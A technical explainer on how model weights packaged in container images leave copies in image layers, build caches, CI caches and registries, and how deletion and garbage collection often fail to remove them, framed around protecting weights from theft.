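# Model weights in container images: the copies that builds, registries and serving nodes keep

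## What a container image is and how weights come to be inside it

A container image is a package that holds a program and the files it needs to run, including libraries, settings and a small operating-system file tree. Software teams build an image once, store it on a server and use it to run identical copies of the program, called containers, on as many machines as they like. Teams that serve machine-learning models work the same way, and many also put the model in the image.

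The valuable part of a model is its weights, the numbers that training produces. They are stored in ordinary files with extensions such as .safetensors, .pth or .h5. A serving program can fetch these files from storage when it starts, or the files can already be in its container image. Engineers call putting the weights in the image "baking". Baking makes deployment easy, but it also means the weights go wherever the image goes, including build caches, registries, mirrors and the disks of serving machines.

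### Layers, config and manifest

Most images follow a format set by the Open Container Initiative (OCI), an industry standards project. Layers make up most of an image. *Bounded-Memory Parallel Image Pulling for Large Container Images* (Vellore Rajakumar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer as a tar archive compressed with gzip, the format people have long used to pass folders between Unix machines. Each layer records one set of file changes, and the layers stacked in order produce the file tree that the program sees. If two layers contain the same path, the program sees the version in the higher layer.

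Besides its layers, an image has a config, a small document that contains the image's creation date, environment variables and start command. Another small document, the manifest, lists the config and layers that make up the image.

Each of these objects is named by its digest, the SHA-256 hash of its bytes. The same bytes always give the same digest, so a machine can recognise a layer it already has and check that a download matches what the publisher uploaded. *KEP-4639* (2024), a design document for Kubernetes, the widely used system for running containers across many machines, gives a small example. Two tiny files go into two layers of 166 and 129 bytes. The config is 47 bytes, and the manifest, which contains the digests of the config and both layers, is 752 bytes. Replacing one of the tiny files with a 20-gigabyte weight file would change one size and a few hashes but leave the structure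 the same.

Quarkslab's *Digging into the OCI image specification* points out that the manifest's digest fixes the contents of the whole image, because the manifest contains the other digests. Changing one weight changes the layer's digest, which changes the manifest's digest. A 64-character hash is inconvenient to type, so people mostly use a tag, a readable name such as model:v3 that points to a manifest. The publisher can move a tag to a different manifest at any time, so a tag, unlike a digest, can refer to different bytes over time.

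### From build to running container

An image usually starts as a Dockerfile, a text file of build instructions. One instruction might install a library, and another, COPY, might copy a folder from the build machine into the image. The build tool runs the instructions and produces the layers, the config and the manifest. The engineer then pushes the image, which uploads all of these to a registry, a server that stores images and distributes them over HTTP. Docker Hub and Amazon's Elastic Container Registry are well-known registries.

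The receiving side is a Kubernetes cluster, whose machines are called nodes. Kubernetes places containers on nodes in pods, which are groups of one or more containers that run together on one node and can share files. Every node runs an agent called the kubelet and a container runtime, such as containerd or CRI-O, that stores images and runs containers.

When Kubernetes assigns a pod to a node, the kubelet calls the runtime to pull the image. The runtime reads the manifest, downloads the layers it does not yet have, checks each against its digest, decompresses it and unpacks the files into a local directory. It also checks a hash of the decompressed bytes against the config. The container can start only when every layer is in place, and it uses those directories as its file system. The model server then opens the weight file like any other file.

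Vellore Rajakumar and colleagues note that during a pull, the compressed layer and its unpacked contents are on disk at the same time. A node can therefore hold two copies of the weights before the model serves any requests.

### The forms that baking takes

The simplest way to include weights is with a COPY step in the build of the serving program's image. That one image then contains the server, its libraries and the weights, so changing the model requires building a new image.

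Other forms give the weights an image of their own. KServe, an open-source system for serving models on Kubernetes, calls its version a modelcar. KServe's *Serving models with OCI images* gives a three-line recipe that starts from a minimal Linux image, makes a folder and copies the model into it. The image runs as a sidecar, a second container in the same pod as the server, and does little more than create a link to its own model folder via /proc, the Linux directory through which processes can get information about one another. The server follows the link and reads the files without copying them.

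At first, the server could start before the modelcar was ready. API Evangelist's *Announcing KServe v0.14* (2024), a repost of the project's release notes, describes the fix. KServe now also runs the image as an init container, which must finish before the main containers start, so the node has already fetched the weights when the server starts. With that change, KServe declared modelcars stable.

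Royer (2025), in *Build and deploy a ModelCar container in OpenShift AI*, gives an operational reason for packaging weights in an image. Without modelcars, users of Red Hat's OpenShift AI platform had to run S3-compatible storage (storage with the same interface as Amazon's S3 service) and might need new procedures for moving models from test to production. Operations teams already have such procedures for images.

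In an older method, the team packages the weights in an image that includes a shell, and an init container copies them to a volume that all containers in the pod can read. The server needs no special support for this, but the node ends up with two copies of the weights, one in the image store and one in the volume. Doubleword's *Faster Model Loading*, a guide from a vendor of inference software, recommends supplying weights through init containers and offers ready-made images of popular models. A companion job pulls the chosen images onto every worker node each hour, whether or not a pod there needs them yet. Operators can restrict the job to nodes with GPUs to save disk space.

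The newest form, the image volume, needs neither the sidecar nor the copying. It is a Kubernetes feature that mounts an image as a read-only folder in a pod. The pod's definition names the image, the kubelet has it pulled, and the runtime merges the layers into one directory and attaches it to the containers configured to use it. The 2024 design document lists, among the intended users, an AI developer who wants language-model weights next to a model server without putting them in the server's image. Kubernetes (2026) made image volumes stable in version 1.36, released in April, and again named models as a use. By then, KServe's developers had already called volume mounts the optimal way to do what modelcars do.

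Putting the weights in a separate image leaves nothing secret in the serving image, so a team can share the serving image freely and update its libraries without producing another multi-gigabyte package that contains the model. The weights are still stored in a registry and on nodes, in the same archive format as before.

### How large the images are

Machine-learning images are big even without a model. Vellore Rajakumar and colleagues at Amazon Web Services (AWS) read the sizes of public images from their registry manifests. The images are mostly frameworks and tools, and nothing in the measurements indicates that they include weights.

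| Image | Use | Compressed size (GiB) | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD ROCm PyTorch training v26.1 | training | 48.5 | 99 |
| NVIDIA NeMo 24.09 | building language models | 31.4 | 111 |
| AWS SGLang container | serving | 19.3 | 61 |
| PyTorch 2.11.0 development image | general | 13.1 | 10 |
| AWS vLLM container | serving | 9.7 | 38 |
| AWS PyTorch training 2.4.0 | training | 9.1 | 28 |

A model with 12 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes about 22 GiB. Including it in the vLLM image would roughly triple the download. Compression saves little space on the weights, which barely grow when the runtime unpacks them, while program files expand about threefold.

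Large images are therefore normal in this field, and a few layers hold most of their bytes. An extra 20 GiB in a registry stands out less than it would among ordinary web applications, and size alone is weak evidence that an image contains a model.

### Who recommends baking, and why

The two big cloud providers that publish detailed advice are lukewarm about putting models in images. Google Cloud's *Best practices* for running models on Cloud Run, its managed container service, recommends downloading models from Cloud Storage and describes images as best suited to models under 10 GB. Building a large image is slow, the network can become the bottleneck, and every change of model requires a new build and deployment. Google's comparison of storage costs is the part most relevant to confidentiality, because it covers the number of copies. Cloud Storage holds one copy of a model, while the registry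 may hold several, one for each different hash of the model layer.

AWS's *Application Scaling and Performance* guide for its managed Kubernetes service ranks baking weights into the image as the least recommended option. AWS still considers it reasonable for small models that rarely change, but for large models with frequent updates it prefers downloading the weights when the container starts. It objects that baking makes images bigger, slows builds and pushes, requires a redeployment for each new model, and is limited by how fast a node can pull from a registry. Both companies' reasons are about speed, cost and convenience, so if a team follows their advice and ends up with fewer copies of its weights, the security it gains is mostly a side effect.

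Red Hat's *About OCI-compliant model containers*, by contrast, presents modelcars as a way to use the versioning, caching, security and distribution systems a company already has for its other containers.

Baking weights into the image has several advantages. An operator who deploys an image by digest knows exactly which weights are running and can check this by comparing a single hash. Google warns that when a server instead fetches its model from a public site at start-up, the model at that address may change, and the service may fail to start if the site is down. Restarts are also quick with a baked image, because a node that already has it does not download the model again. AWS has reservations about baking but credits it with consistency, reproducibility and simpler dependency management.

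Baking weights into the image can remove a storage credential from the server. A server that downloads its own weights needs such a credential, and an intruder who takes over the server may be able to use it to read other models as well. When the weights are in the image, the node pulls them with the credentials it uses for all images, and the serving process never handles those credentials. The benefit is smaller in systems that already separate downloading from serving. KServe, for example, can download weights from cloud storage in an init container that finishes before the server starts. In either case, the intruder can still read the weights that the server is serving.

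### Why an archive in a registry is a problem

A layer is named by its digest, a hash that lets anyone check that the bytes are correct but does not encrypt them. Anyone the registry allows to pull the image can download the layer and extract the weight file with standard tools. They don't need a GPU or a running container, and they don't have to send the model queries that its owner might log or limit.

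*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains that someone who steals a model's weights can use them without the data, computing power and know-how needed to reproduce them. The thief needs only the model's architecture, which they might work out from the structure of the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. A serving image may make working out the architecture unnecessary, since it often also contains the model's configuration files and a working server.

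The second half of the problem is that every system on the path from build to container is designed to keep layers for reuse, because moving them is slow. Build tools cache the results of earlier steps, and a file deleted in a later step remains in the layer below. In Kubernetes, the kubelet leaves unused images on the node for a time in case another pod needs them. AWS advises customers with slow start-ups to pull images onto nodes in advance, to create new nodes from disk snapshots that already contain the images, and to keep outside images in a private registry that fetches and stores them on request. These measures are sensible for a web server's image, but when the image contains weights, each one creates another full copy, often under the control of a different team.

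RAND instead advises keeping weights in few places. Its report defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strength of the attacker that each should stop. At SL2, which is meant to stop most opportunistic professionals, an organisation should hold all copies on a limited number of monitored systems with access control, which RAND treats as a precondition for many other protections. The organisation should also either prevent stray copies or search for them regularly. At SL3, which is meant to stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, it should keep the weights in a small number of centrally managed locations where staff cannot simply make another copy. The report lists exploiting additional, less secure copies as a separate method of attack, and gives the example of Uber, whose database backups attackers found in a less protected environment.

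RAND wrote this framework for developers of the most advanced models. It excludes models that are already public, because guarding one copy of those achieves nothing. A company that bakes an unmodified open model into an image therefore has little reason to guard the copy in its image. A company that has trained a model on its own data falls somewhere in between and will have to decide which level is worth the expense. RAND has since extended the framework to algorithmic insights, the research knowledge behind a model, and its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities.

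Baked weights could probably meet these standards at SL2, with effort. A private registry that logs every pull could reasonably count as one of the few approved locations, provided that the same controls cover the build machines, mirrors and nodes. SL3 is much harder, because RAND would deny even authorised users direct read access to the weights, and an ordinary image pull gives them that access. One arrangement RAND suggests for SL3 caps the output of a server holding the weights at 400 kilobytes an hour, whereas a single node in the AWS engineers' tests pulled a 48.5 GiB image in under three minutes.

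## How a build writes weights into layers and leaves copies in build caches

The first copies of baked weights appear on the build machine, before anyone pushes the image to a registry. Some are easy to overlook because the build cache can hold files that never enter the image.

### What each instruction adds to the image

A build tool runs a Dockerfile's instructions in order and adds a layer for each one that changes files, but not for those that only set metadata, such as a label or the start command. According to Docker's *Storage drivers*, removing files also adds a new layer.

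OCI's *Image Layer Filesystem Changeset*, the part of the image specification that defines layers, describes how a build tool creates one. The tool compares the file tree before and after an instruction and writes the differences to a tar archive. The archive contains added and modified files in full, so changing one byte of a weight file stores the whole file again. For a removed file, the tool adds a whiteout, an empty file named ".wh." followed by the removed file's name.

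When a container runtime combines the layers, it hides any file in the lower layers that a whiteout names, along with the whiteout itself. The lower layer does not change, and other images may share it. A program in the container therefore cannot see the deleted file, but anyone who downloads the lower layer on its own can extract the file with tar.

The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take 140 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter. Engineers often convert such a model to 8 bits, which halves its size so that it fits on fewer GPUs, but loses some precision. A Dockerfile might do this in three steps. Step 1 copies in the 16-bit weights and produces a 140 GB layer. Step 2 writes the 8-bit version and produces a 70 GB layer. Step 3 deletes the 16-bit files, and its layer contains only whiteouts, a few kilobytes at most.

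A container started from this image shows 70 GB of weights, but the image holds 210 GB, and compression does little to reduce that. The hidden 140 GB is the original 16-bit weights, so a team that believes it ships only the 8-bit model is also distributing the original. The 16-bit weights are more valuable because they are a better starting point for further training, and nobody can recover the lost precision from the 8-bit version.

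The original is easy to find. An image's config lists the commands that built it, and Docker's history command prints the size of each layer next to its command, so a 140 GB copy followed by a deletion stands out. The whiteouts in the third layer also contain the names of the deleted files or folders. Someone who wants the 16-bit weights can then fetch only the layer that contains them, using its digest.

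### Changes that store a file twice

An OCI layer must record a file's owner and permissions, and the format has no entry for a change of attributes alone, so changing either one stores the whole file again. If a fourth step changes the owner of the 8-bit weights, it adds another 70 GB copy, and the image grows to 280 GB. The new layer has a different digest, so a registry stores it separately even if it already has the same weights. This mistake is easy to make in a serving image because the build runs as the administrator but the server should run as an ordinary user, so someone adds a change of owner at the end.

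Docker demonstrates the effect with a 39-byte script. The first step copies in the whole project folder and creates a layer of 222 bytes, the combined size of the script and the two Dockerfiles beside it. The next step makes the script executable, which creates a second layer of 39 bytes. A weights file forgotten in the folder would enter the image the same way as the Dockerfiles. Teams can prevent this with a .dockerignore file, which lists what the build should leave out.

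Moving a file also duplicates it, because the new path counts as an addition and the old one as a removal. On Linux, many build tools stack layers with a file system called overlayfs. According to Brown's *Overlay Filesystem*, overlayfs by default returns an error when a program tries to rename a folder from a lower layer, and the standard mv command then copies the whole folder. Overlayfs has an option to copy only the metadata when a file's owner or permissions change. This saves disk space on the build machine, but the finished layer must still contain the whole file.

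Both kinds of duplicate are easy to avoid. The COPY instruction can set the files' owner and permissions as it copies them directly into their final folder. A single RUN instruction, which executes shell commands, can download the weights, convert them and delete the originals. The build tool compares the file tree only before and after each instruction, so files created and deleted within one instruction never reach a layer.

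### Multi-stage builds and squashing

Another remedy is a multi-stage build, in which the Dockerfile has several stages, each with its own starting image, and the last stage copies what it needs from the others. In the example, the first stage would load the 16-bit weights and convert them, and the last would copy only the 8-bit files. The final image contains only the last stage's layers, so it would carry 70 GB of weights. Microsoft's *The Hidden Risks of Docker Build Time Arguments* (2025) shows that the first stage is also absent from the image's history. After a switch to two stages, Docker's history command listed only the final copying step and the starting image.

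Squashing merges the layers of an existing image into one. Microsoft does it with standard commands that run a container, export its file tree as an archive, and import the archive as a new image. The export contains only the files visible inside the container, so it leaves out the hidden originals. However, the squashed image no longer shares layers with other images, so each new version of the server requires storing and transferring the weights again, even if they have not changed.

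Neither method removes the originals from the build machine. The table compares the ways of building the example, counting only weights. The last column applies if the cache has room for everything.

| Build | Container shows | Image carries | Local cache can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate steps | 70 GB | 210 GB | 210 GB, with originals |
| Three steps, then a change of owner | 70 GB | 280 GB | 280 GB, with originals |
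| Two stages | 70 GB | 70 GB | 280 GB, with originals |
| Three steps, then squashing | 70 GB | 70 GB | 210 GB, with originals |
| One RUN that downloads, converts and deletes | 70 GB | 70 GB | 70 GB, without originals |

The two-stage build produces a small image but leaves a large cache, with 210 GB of layers from the first stage and another 70 GB from the final copying step. The image is safe to give to someone who should have only the 8-bit version, but the build machine needs as much protection as before because the first stage's layers remain in its cache.

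### Caches on the build machine

A build cache lets a later build skip any step whose instruction and inputs have not changed. Docker now builds with BuildKit, an engine from the open-source Moby project. BuildKit always keeps a local cache and can also export it elsewhere. Docker's *Cache storage backends* describes an external cache as almost essential in continuous integration (CI), where automated systems build and test software after each change, because CI machines usually keep little or nothing between runs.

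The table summarises the defaults, drawing mainly on Docker's *Build garbage collection*, Moby's *BuildKit* (2026) and GitHub's *cache action usage*.

| Cache | Who can read it | Size limit | When entries go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local cache | administrators of the build machine | 20 GB on Docker Desktop; elsewhere 100 GB or 60% of the disk, whichever is lower | after 60 days without use, or over the limit (with exceptions) |
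| Cache mounts | the same administrators, and builds that attach the same mount | part of the local limit | after 48 hours without use, once over a small threshold |
| Persistent CI disk | administrators, and jobs that control Docker on that machine | as for the local cache, unless the operator sets another | as for the local cache |
| Registry | anyone who may pull from the cache's repository | none set by BuildKit | when the registry deletes them |
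| Object storage | anyone with read access to the storage | none set by BuildKit | when the owner's expiry rule deletes them |
| GitHub Actions | anyone who can open a pull request, within branch limits | 10 GB per repository, which owners can raise | after 7 days without access, or over the limit |

The local cache holds the layers of every step, including the early stages of a multi-stage build. It can also hold the build context, which is the folder of files the user gives the build. If the 16-bit weights come from that folder, the cache may temporarily hold them both as context and as a layer. A standalone BuildKit keeps all this under /var/lib/buildkit, where reading the files normally takes administrator rights. Operators can also open BuildKit to the network so that several teams share one builder. Access to the cached files then also depends on who can send it builds.

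The 60-day rule can leave weights in the cache for longer than 60 days. Garbage collection keeps a reserved amount of cache, which is 20 GB on Docker Desktop and, on other builders, 10 GB or a tenth of the disk, whichever is lower. On those other builders, according to Docker, the rule also takes effect only when usage exceeds 100 GB. A model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 GB at 16 bits, so it could stay in the cache indefinitely on a builder with a large disk and little other work.

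A 140 GB layer exceeds the default limits by itself, so the next garbage collection should remove it from the cache. But teams that regularly build such images have a reason to raise the limits, because without the cached layer every build has to copy the weights again. If the machine also stores a finished image that contains the layer, the layer stays on disk as long as the image does.

A cache mount is a folder that BuildKit attaches to a RUN instruction and keeps for the next build, without including its contents in the image. Developers mostly use cache mounts for downloaded software packages, but they work equally well for downloaded models. The conversion step could read the 16-bit originals from the mount and write only the 8-bit version to the image, but the originals would remain on the builder. BuildKit identifies a cache mount by its path unless the Dockerfile gives it another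 name, so another project's build on a shared builder can attach the same folder and read its contents.

Builders clear cache mounts and build contexts that have gone unused for 48 hours once they exceed about 2.8 GB on Docker Desktop or 512 MB on other builders. A large model exceeds either limit, but a project that builds every day keeps its mount because each build restarts the 48 hours. BuildKit does not save these mounts to GitHub's cache by default, according to Docker's *Cache management with GitHub Actions*. The same guide recommends a workaround that copies the contents out through temporary containers, and a team that uses it for models sends the original model files to GitHub.

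On most CI machines, the local cache disappears with the machine when the job ends. But some organisations run their own machines with permanent disks, and some vendors sell disks that survive between jobs. Weights from one job remain on these disks when the next job begins, possibly for a different project. Avrea, a CI vendor, gives Docker's default builder on such a disk a cache budget of half the disk or 20 GiB, whichever is smaller. The budget does not cover pulled images, and turning the feature off leaves existing data on the disk.

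### Caches that a build exports

The most important setting for an exported cache is its mode. With mode=min, the default, BuildKit exports only the layers of the final image. With mode=max, it also exports the layers of all intermediate steps. For the two-stage build, min exports the 70 GB of 8-bit weights, and max also exports the 140 GB of originals. For the three-step build, both modes export the originals because the image contains them.

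Docker suggests trying both modes because max lets later builds skip more steps. Most of the ready-made examples in its GitHub Actions guide use max, so a team that copies one may export its original weights without deciding to.

The inline cache creates no further copy of the weights, because it supports only min mode, adds some metadata to the image's config, and leaves the layers unchanged.

**Registry.** A registry cache is a separate image that contains only the cache. According to Docker's *Registry cache*, the team can store it at any address other than the serving image's own, whether under another tag in the same repository, in a different repository or at a different registry. Registries commonly grant access by repository, so if the cache is in the same repository as the serving image, everyone who can pull the 8-bit model can also pull whatever a max-mode cache contains. Storing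 the cache in a repository that only the build system can read avoids this.

A new export to the same tag replaces the previous cache, but the old layers stay until the registry's garbage collection removes them. Docker also describes keeping a separate cache for each branch of the code, and each branch's tag can keep old weights in the registry after the main branch has switched to newer ones.

**Object storage.** In Amazon S3, BuildKit stores each layer as an object named by its digest. Anyone who can read the bucket can download the weights without a registry account, and the registry's logs won't show the download. According to Docker's *Amazon S3 cache*, the builder connects with ordinary AWS credentials, so it is worth checking who else has credentials for the bucket. Microsoft's Azure Blob Storage works similarly.

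BuildKit leaves it to the owner of the cache bucket to delete old layers. While builds continue to export an unchanged layer, BuildKit refreshes its timestamp every 24 hours by default, so an expiry rule on the bucket can remove only the layers that builds no longer export. With a 14-day rule, weights would be deleted about two weeks after the last build that exported them. Without a rule, they stay in the bucket. Moby documents the timestamp feature only for S3.

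The GitHub Actions cache potentially has the most readers. GitHub advises against putting sensitive information in it, because anyone who can open a pull request against a repository, including from a fork (their own copy of the repository), can read the caches of the branch that the request targets. That means almost anyone with a GitHub account if the repository is public, and everyone with read access to the code if it is private. The people with read access may well outnumber those allowed to pull the image.

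A CI run can restore caches from its own branch and the default branch, and a run for a pull request can also restore them from the target branch, but neither can restore caches from sibling branches. Weights cached on the default branch are therefore available to every run in the repository, while fewer runs can restore those cached on an experimental branch. To prevent outsiders from planting malicious files, GitHub stops runs they can trigger from writing to the default branch's cache. Those runs can still read the cache, so the rule does not keep the weights in it confidential.

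The 10 GB limit keeps large models out by default, though a model with 7 billion parameters at 8 bits fits. GitHub saves a cache that exceeds the limit, then starts evicting caches, beginning with the least recently used. Owners of personal repositories can raise the limit to as much as 10 TB, and at GitHub's listed prices 210 GB would cost about $14 a month. Docker's *GitHub Actions cache* gives a default export timeout of ten minutes, and exporting 140 GB in that time would require a steady 233 MB per second. A team can lengthen the timeout or use the same export method with another company's cache server. Avrea runs one next to its CI machines, and GitHub's limits do not apply there.

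Workflows can also export the cache to an ordinary folder and save that folder in GitHub's cache. Each export leaves the layers from earlier exports in the folder, so the 16-bit originals can remain there after the Dockerfile is corrected. Setting reset=true prevents this, but the option requires version 0.35.0 or later of Docker's build client.

### Download tokens in the build history

A build that downloads private weights needs a credential, such as an access token for the model store. If the token ends up in the image, anyone who extracts the token can download everything it allows, which can include other models, even ones added after the image was built.

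Developers often pass a token as a build argument, a value they supply when they start the build. Microsoft found a customer's teams doing this with the credentials for an internal package store. To show the problem, Microsoft's engineers built an image using the argument "mysecretkey" in a command. Docker's history command then printed the value in plain text. The customer's credentials allowed writing to the store as well as reading from it, so a person with access to an image could have put malicious packages there.

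Docker's *Build variables* warns that build arguments may persist in the image's metadata and history. Environment variables set in the Dockerfile persist too, and every container started from the image receives them. If a build copies in a credentials file and deletes it in a later step, the file remains in the lower layer, just as deleted weights do.

A multi-stage build keeps an argument out of the final image's history if only an early stage uses it. The value can still leak through a provenance attestation, a record of how the image was built that BuildKit can attach to it. Docker's *Provenance attestations* describes two levels of detail: min, the default, omits the values of build arguments, while max includes them, along with the exact build steps and the full Dockerfile. Docker recommends max where possible, which is reasonable only for teams that pass no secrets as build arguments.

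Build secrets solve the problem properly. According to Docker's *Build secrets*, the user gives the secret to the build client, and BuildKit makes it available to a single RUN instruction as a temporary file or an environment variable. BuildKit does not write the mounted secret to the layer, and provenance attestations never include it. One of Docker's examples uses AWS credentials this way to copy files from S3, and a team could fetch weights with a similar command. When Microsoft repeated its test with a build secret, the history contained the variable's name but no longer its value.

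A build secret protects only the credential. The downloaded weights still go into the layer, and the image history still shows the download command, which may include the address of the storage bucket. If the download tool saves a copy of the token in the home folder, that file enters the layer too. Docker has an automatic check, *SecretsUsedInArgOrEnv*, that warns about arguments and environment variables whose names suggest a secret. Because the check is based on names, it would probably miss a token in a variable called DOWNLOAD_OPTIONS.

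Rebuilding with a build secret does not change images that people have already pulled, so the team has to revoke the token if an earlier image contained it.

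## How registries store, delete and replicate layers

A push copies the weights from the build machine to the registry, where they may stay for years. The registry lists images by name but stores their contents as files named by hash. Deleting an image from the list often leaves the file containing the weights in storage.

### Blobs, manifests and tags

Registries answer a standard set of HTTP requests, defined in the Open Container Initiative's distribution specification. A registry stores each layer or config as a blob, identified by its digest. To push an image, a client uploads the blobs first and then the manifest, which the registry must keep byte for byte as the client sent it.

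A pull normally starts with the manifest, but the specification lets clients fetch content in any order. Someone who knows the digest of the weights layer can skip the manifest and request the layer directly if they have read access to the repository (the named collection of images) that contains it.

A registry needs only one copy of a layer, however many images include it. If two build machines produce the same layer, the second can skip the upload. A client can also ask the registry to mount a blob, which makes a layer from one repository available in another without a new upload. Version 1.1 of the specification, announced in the Open Container Initiative's *OCI Image and Distribution Specs v1.1 Releases* (2024), added anonymous mounts, in which the client gives only the digest and the registry looks for the blob. According to AWS's *Blob mounting in Amazon ECR*, Amazon's registry shares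 layers between repositories only if the customer enables it, and only within a single registry.

Sharing layers between repositories saves a lot of storage, but one repository's access list may not protect a layer that another repository also uses. Suppose a research team keeps its 70 GB model in a private repository, and a product team builds a demo on the same weights layer and stores it where the whole company can pull it. The registry may store that layer as a single blob, and everyone in the company can download it through the demo's repository, even if the research team tightens access to its own.

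Mounting needs its own access check. If a registry mounted any blob on request, anyone who had a repository and knew the digest of someone else's weights could mount the weights into that repository and download them. The specification's mounting rules don't include this check, so each registry has to add it.

A registry can also hold the same weights as several blobs, for example if their owner or compression has changed. Version 1.1 added support for zstd, which typically produces smaller files than gzip and uses less processor time. When a team switches to zstd, it uploads its weights again, and the gzip version stays until someone removes it. The two versions have different digests, so a search for one will not find the other.

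Operators who run their own registry also choose where it stores blobs. Distribution, the open-source server also known as the Docker Registry, can keep them on a local disk or in a storage bucket at Amazon, Microsoft or Google, according to the copy of its configuration reference in the FrostFS project's fork. Anyone who can read that disk or bucket can read the layers without a registry account.

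### Deleting a tag, a manifest or a blob

The specification makes deletion optional. A registry may disable it entirely, or allow people to delete manifests but not tags. Distribution disables it by default. Until the operator enables it in the settings, a team can push weights to the registry but cannot remove them with the standard requests.

If the registry allows it, an engineer can delete the tag model:v3 and leave everything else in place. Tangled's *Rust implementation of OCI Distribution Spec with granular access control* includes a later text of the specification, under which a request for the deleted tag returns 404 ("not found"). The manifest still exists, so a pull by digest still works. Many people may have the digest, because it appears in deployment files that pin an exact image and often in build logs.

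An untagged image is also hard to find. The specification defines requests for listing a repository's tags and the objects attached to a given manifest, such as signatures, but none for listing untagged manifests. An auditor who relies on the standard requests would miss an image that anyone with its digest can still pull. A registry product's own interface may show more.

Signatures can reveal the digest of a deleted image. On registries that don't support requests to list attached objects, signing tools store a signature under a tag named "sha256-" followed by the signed image's digest. Deleting model:v3 does not delete this tag. Anyone who lists the repository's tags can read the digest from the tag's name and use it to pull the supposedly deleted model.

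**Deleting a manifest** causes requests for its digest and for every tag that pointed to it to return 404, so an ordinary pull of the image fails. Distribution finds those tags by checking every tag in the repository.

However, the layers are separate blobs, and the specification does not require the registry to delete them with the manifest. *Garbage collection*, openSUSE's copy of a guide from the Distribution project, explains that a deleted object can no longer be read through the registry's interface, but here only the manifest has been deleted. A person who saved the manifest before it was deleted, a file of perhaps a few kilobytes, can find the digest of the weights layer in it and request the 70 GB directly.

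**Blob.** Another request deletes a blob by its digest. Distribution then stops serving the layer, but its bytes initially remain on disk. Blob deletion is therefore useful in an emergency when a team wants to stop downloads at once. The request names one repository, so the team should repeat it for every repository that contains the layer.

The replies to these requests are easy to misread. A registry acknowledges a deletion with the code 202, which in HTTP means the server has accepted the request but may not have finished acting on it. Distribution returns 404 when it cannot find a manifest or tag, and according to a change to its documentation recorded by openSUSE, clients can then assume that someone has already deleted it. A clean-up script with a misspelled repository name would get the same 404 and could report success while the weights remained available under the correct name.

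Deleting an image also has different effects in different tools. Skopeo, a command-line program for working with registries, deletes the manifest that a tag points to, which may also remove other tags, according to Debian's *skopeo-delete(1)*. In Harbor, an open-source registry, deletion removes the manifest and all its tags, according to *Deleting Artifacts* in the version 2.0 documentation. An AWS example for Amazon's registry shows a prompt to confirm deleting the same combination. Google Cloud's *Method* documents a separate request, with its own permission, for deleting a tag in Artifact Registry. An administrator who hears that a colleague has "deleted the image" therefore needs to ask what was deleted and with which tool.

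### Garbage collection

None of these requests frees the disk space. Garbage collection does that by deleting blobs that no manifest refers to. Distribution's guide lists security as well as disk space among the reasons to run it, since an operator may want to be sure that certain layers no longer exist.

Distribution's garbage collector first reads all the manifests in the registry and lists the digests they contain. It then goes through all the blobs and deletes those not on the list.

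In the guide's example, image A has layers a and b, and image B has layers a and c. After someone deletes B's manifest, the collector removes that manifest and layer c, but keeps layer a because A still uses it. This removes the model if a is the server and c is a model, but if a is the model and c is a newer version of the server, it removes only that server version and keeps the weights. A team that has released ten versions of its server on the same weights has to delete all ten manifests before the collector can remove the weights.

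By the same rule, a deleted weights layer should stay on disk while any manifest still lists it, even if the registry no longer serves it. The collector uses manifests to determine which blobs to keep.

In Distribution, garbage collection is a command that someone has to run. The guide advises making the registry read-only or stopping it first, because the collector may delete layers of an image that a client is still uploading. Read-only mode requires a restart before and after the collection, and nobody can push in between, so operators have a reason to put it off. A dry run lists the blobs the collector would delete without deleting them, so the operator can check for the digest of the weights in advance.

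Harbor's *Garbage Collection* likewise tells users they must run garbage collection to free space. Running it requires system administrator rights, so a model team without them has to ask someone else to finish the deletion. Harbor also offers a dry run and can spread the work over several parallel workers.

*Garbage Collection and Terminal Deletion of Images*, from the hosted registry vendor Container Registry, explains that the delete button removes only the entry in the interface. The hidden layers can still count toward the storage quota, so customers may reach it even though they see few images. If storage use doesn't change after a team deletes a 70 GB model, that is a sign that the weights are still there.

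Quay, Red Hat's registry, collects garbage automatically by default. In the documentation for version 3.9, Red Hat notes that operators may turn this off to control when collection happens. Untagged images, manifests and layers then stay in storage.

### What survives a collection

Untagged manifests are the most important things that garbage collection leaves behind. Distribution's collector normally keeps all of a manifest's layers, even if the manifest has no tag. The version of its code kept by FrostFS has a separate option for removing untagged manifests, and Harbor has a similar option. Selhorn writes in a change to GitLab's documentation that GitLab's registry also keeps untagged manifests and all layers by default, so that people can fetch everything by digest.

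When a team reuses a tag for a new version, the tag moves to the new manifest and the previous one is left untagged. Suppose a team retrains a 7-billion-parameter model every week and pushes each version as model:latest. After a year, the tag list shows one model, but the registry holds 52 versions, about 728 GB of weights at 14 GB each. Routine garbage collection with the option off removes none of them.

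Repeatedly exporting a build cache to the same tag can also leave earlier manifests untagged, so garbage collection that keeps untagged manifests also keeps the layers of earlier caches.

Turning the option on can break deployments by digest, which may rely on a manifest that has no tag. If the collector removes that manifest, nodes that already have the image can continue to use it, but a new node cannot pull it. GitLab's documentation calls the command that removes untagged manifests a destructive operation. It is safer to check which digests are in use before running the command.

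**Multi-platform images.** An image built for several processor types has an index, which is a manifest that lists a separate manifest for each type. The weights do not depend on the processor, so the versions may share a weights layer. If they do, deleting one version leaves the layer in use by the others. Registries may also reject requests to delete a manifest that an index lists. In an example from AWS, Amazon's registry rejects a request to delete a signature because a manifest list still refers to it.

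**Unfinished uploads.** The specification lets clients upload a large blob in chunks and resume after a lost connection, so the registry has to keep the part it has received. If the upload of a 140 GB layer breaks off after 100 GB, most of the weights stay on the registry's disk but belong to no image. Nobody can pull them, but an administrator could unpack the archive up to the point where it ends. Distribution checks for abandoned uploads every 24 hours and deletes those older than a week. Quay 3.9 checks hourly for leftovers from uploads to Amazon S3 and by default deletes those older than two days.

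A push can also fail after the layers have arrived but before the manifest does. The registry then has a complete weights layer that no manifest refers to. Garbage collection should remove it, but until then anyone who knows the digest and has read access to the repository can request it.

**Retention rules.** Any rule that preserves a manifest also preserves its layers, because the garbage collector keeps everything a remaining manifest lists. Quay has a retention feature called time machine, with a configurable expiration time for tags. A team that uses it should check this setting before assuming that a deleted tag's layers are gone.

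A registry's automatic expiry feature may delete only an image's tags, which is the first step of deletion. The weights would then remain until garbage collection removes the manifest and the layers. A participant in a GitHub discussion understood ttl.sh, a registry for short-lived images, to delete tags after a set time.

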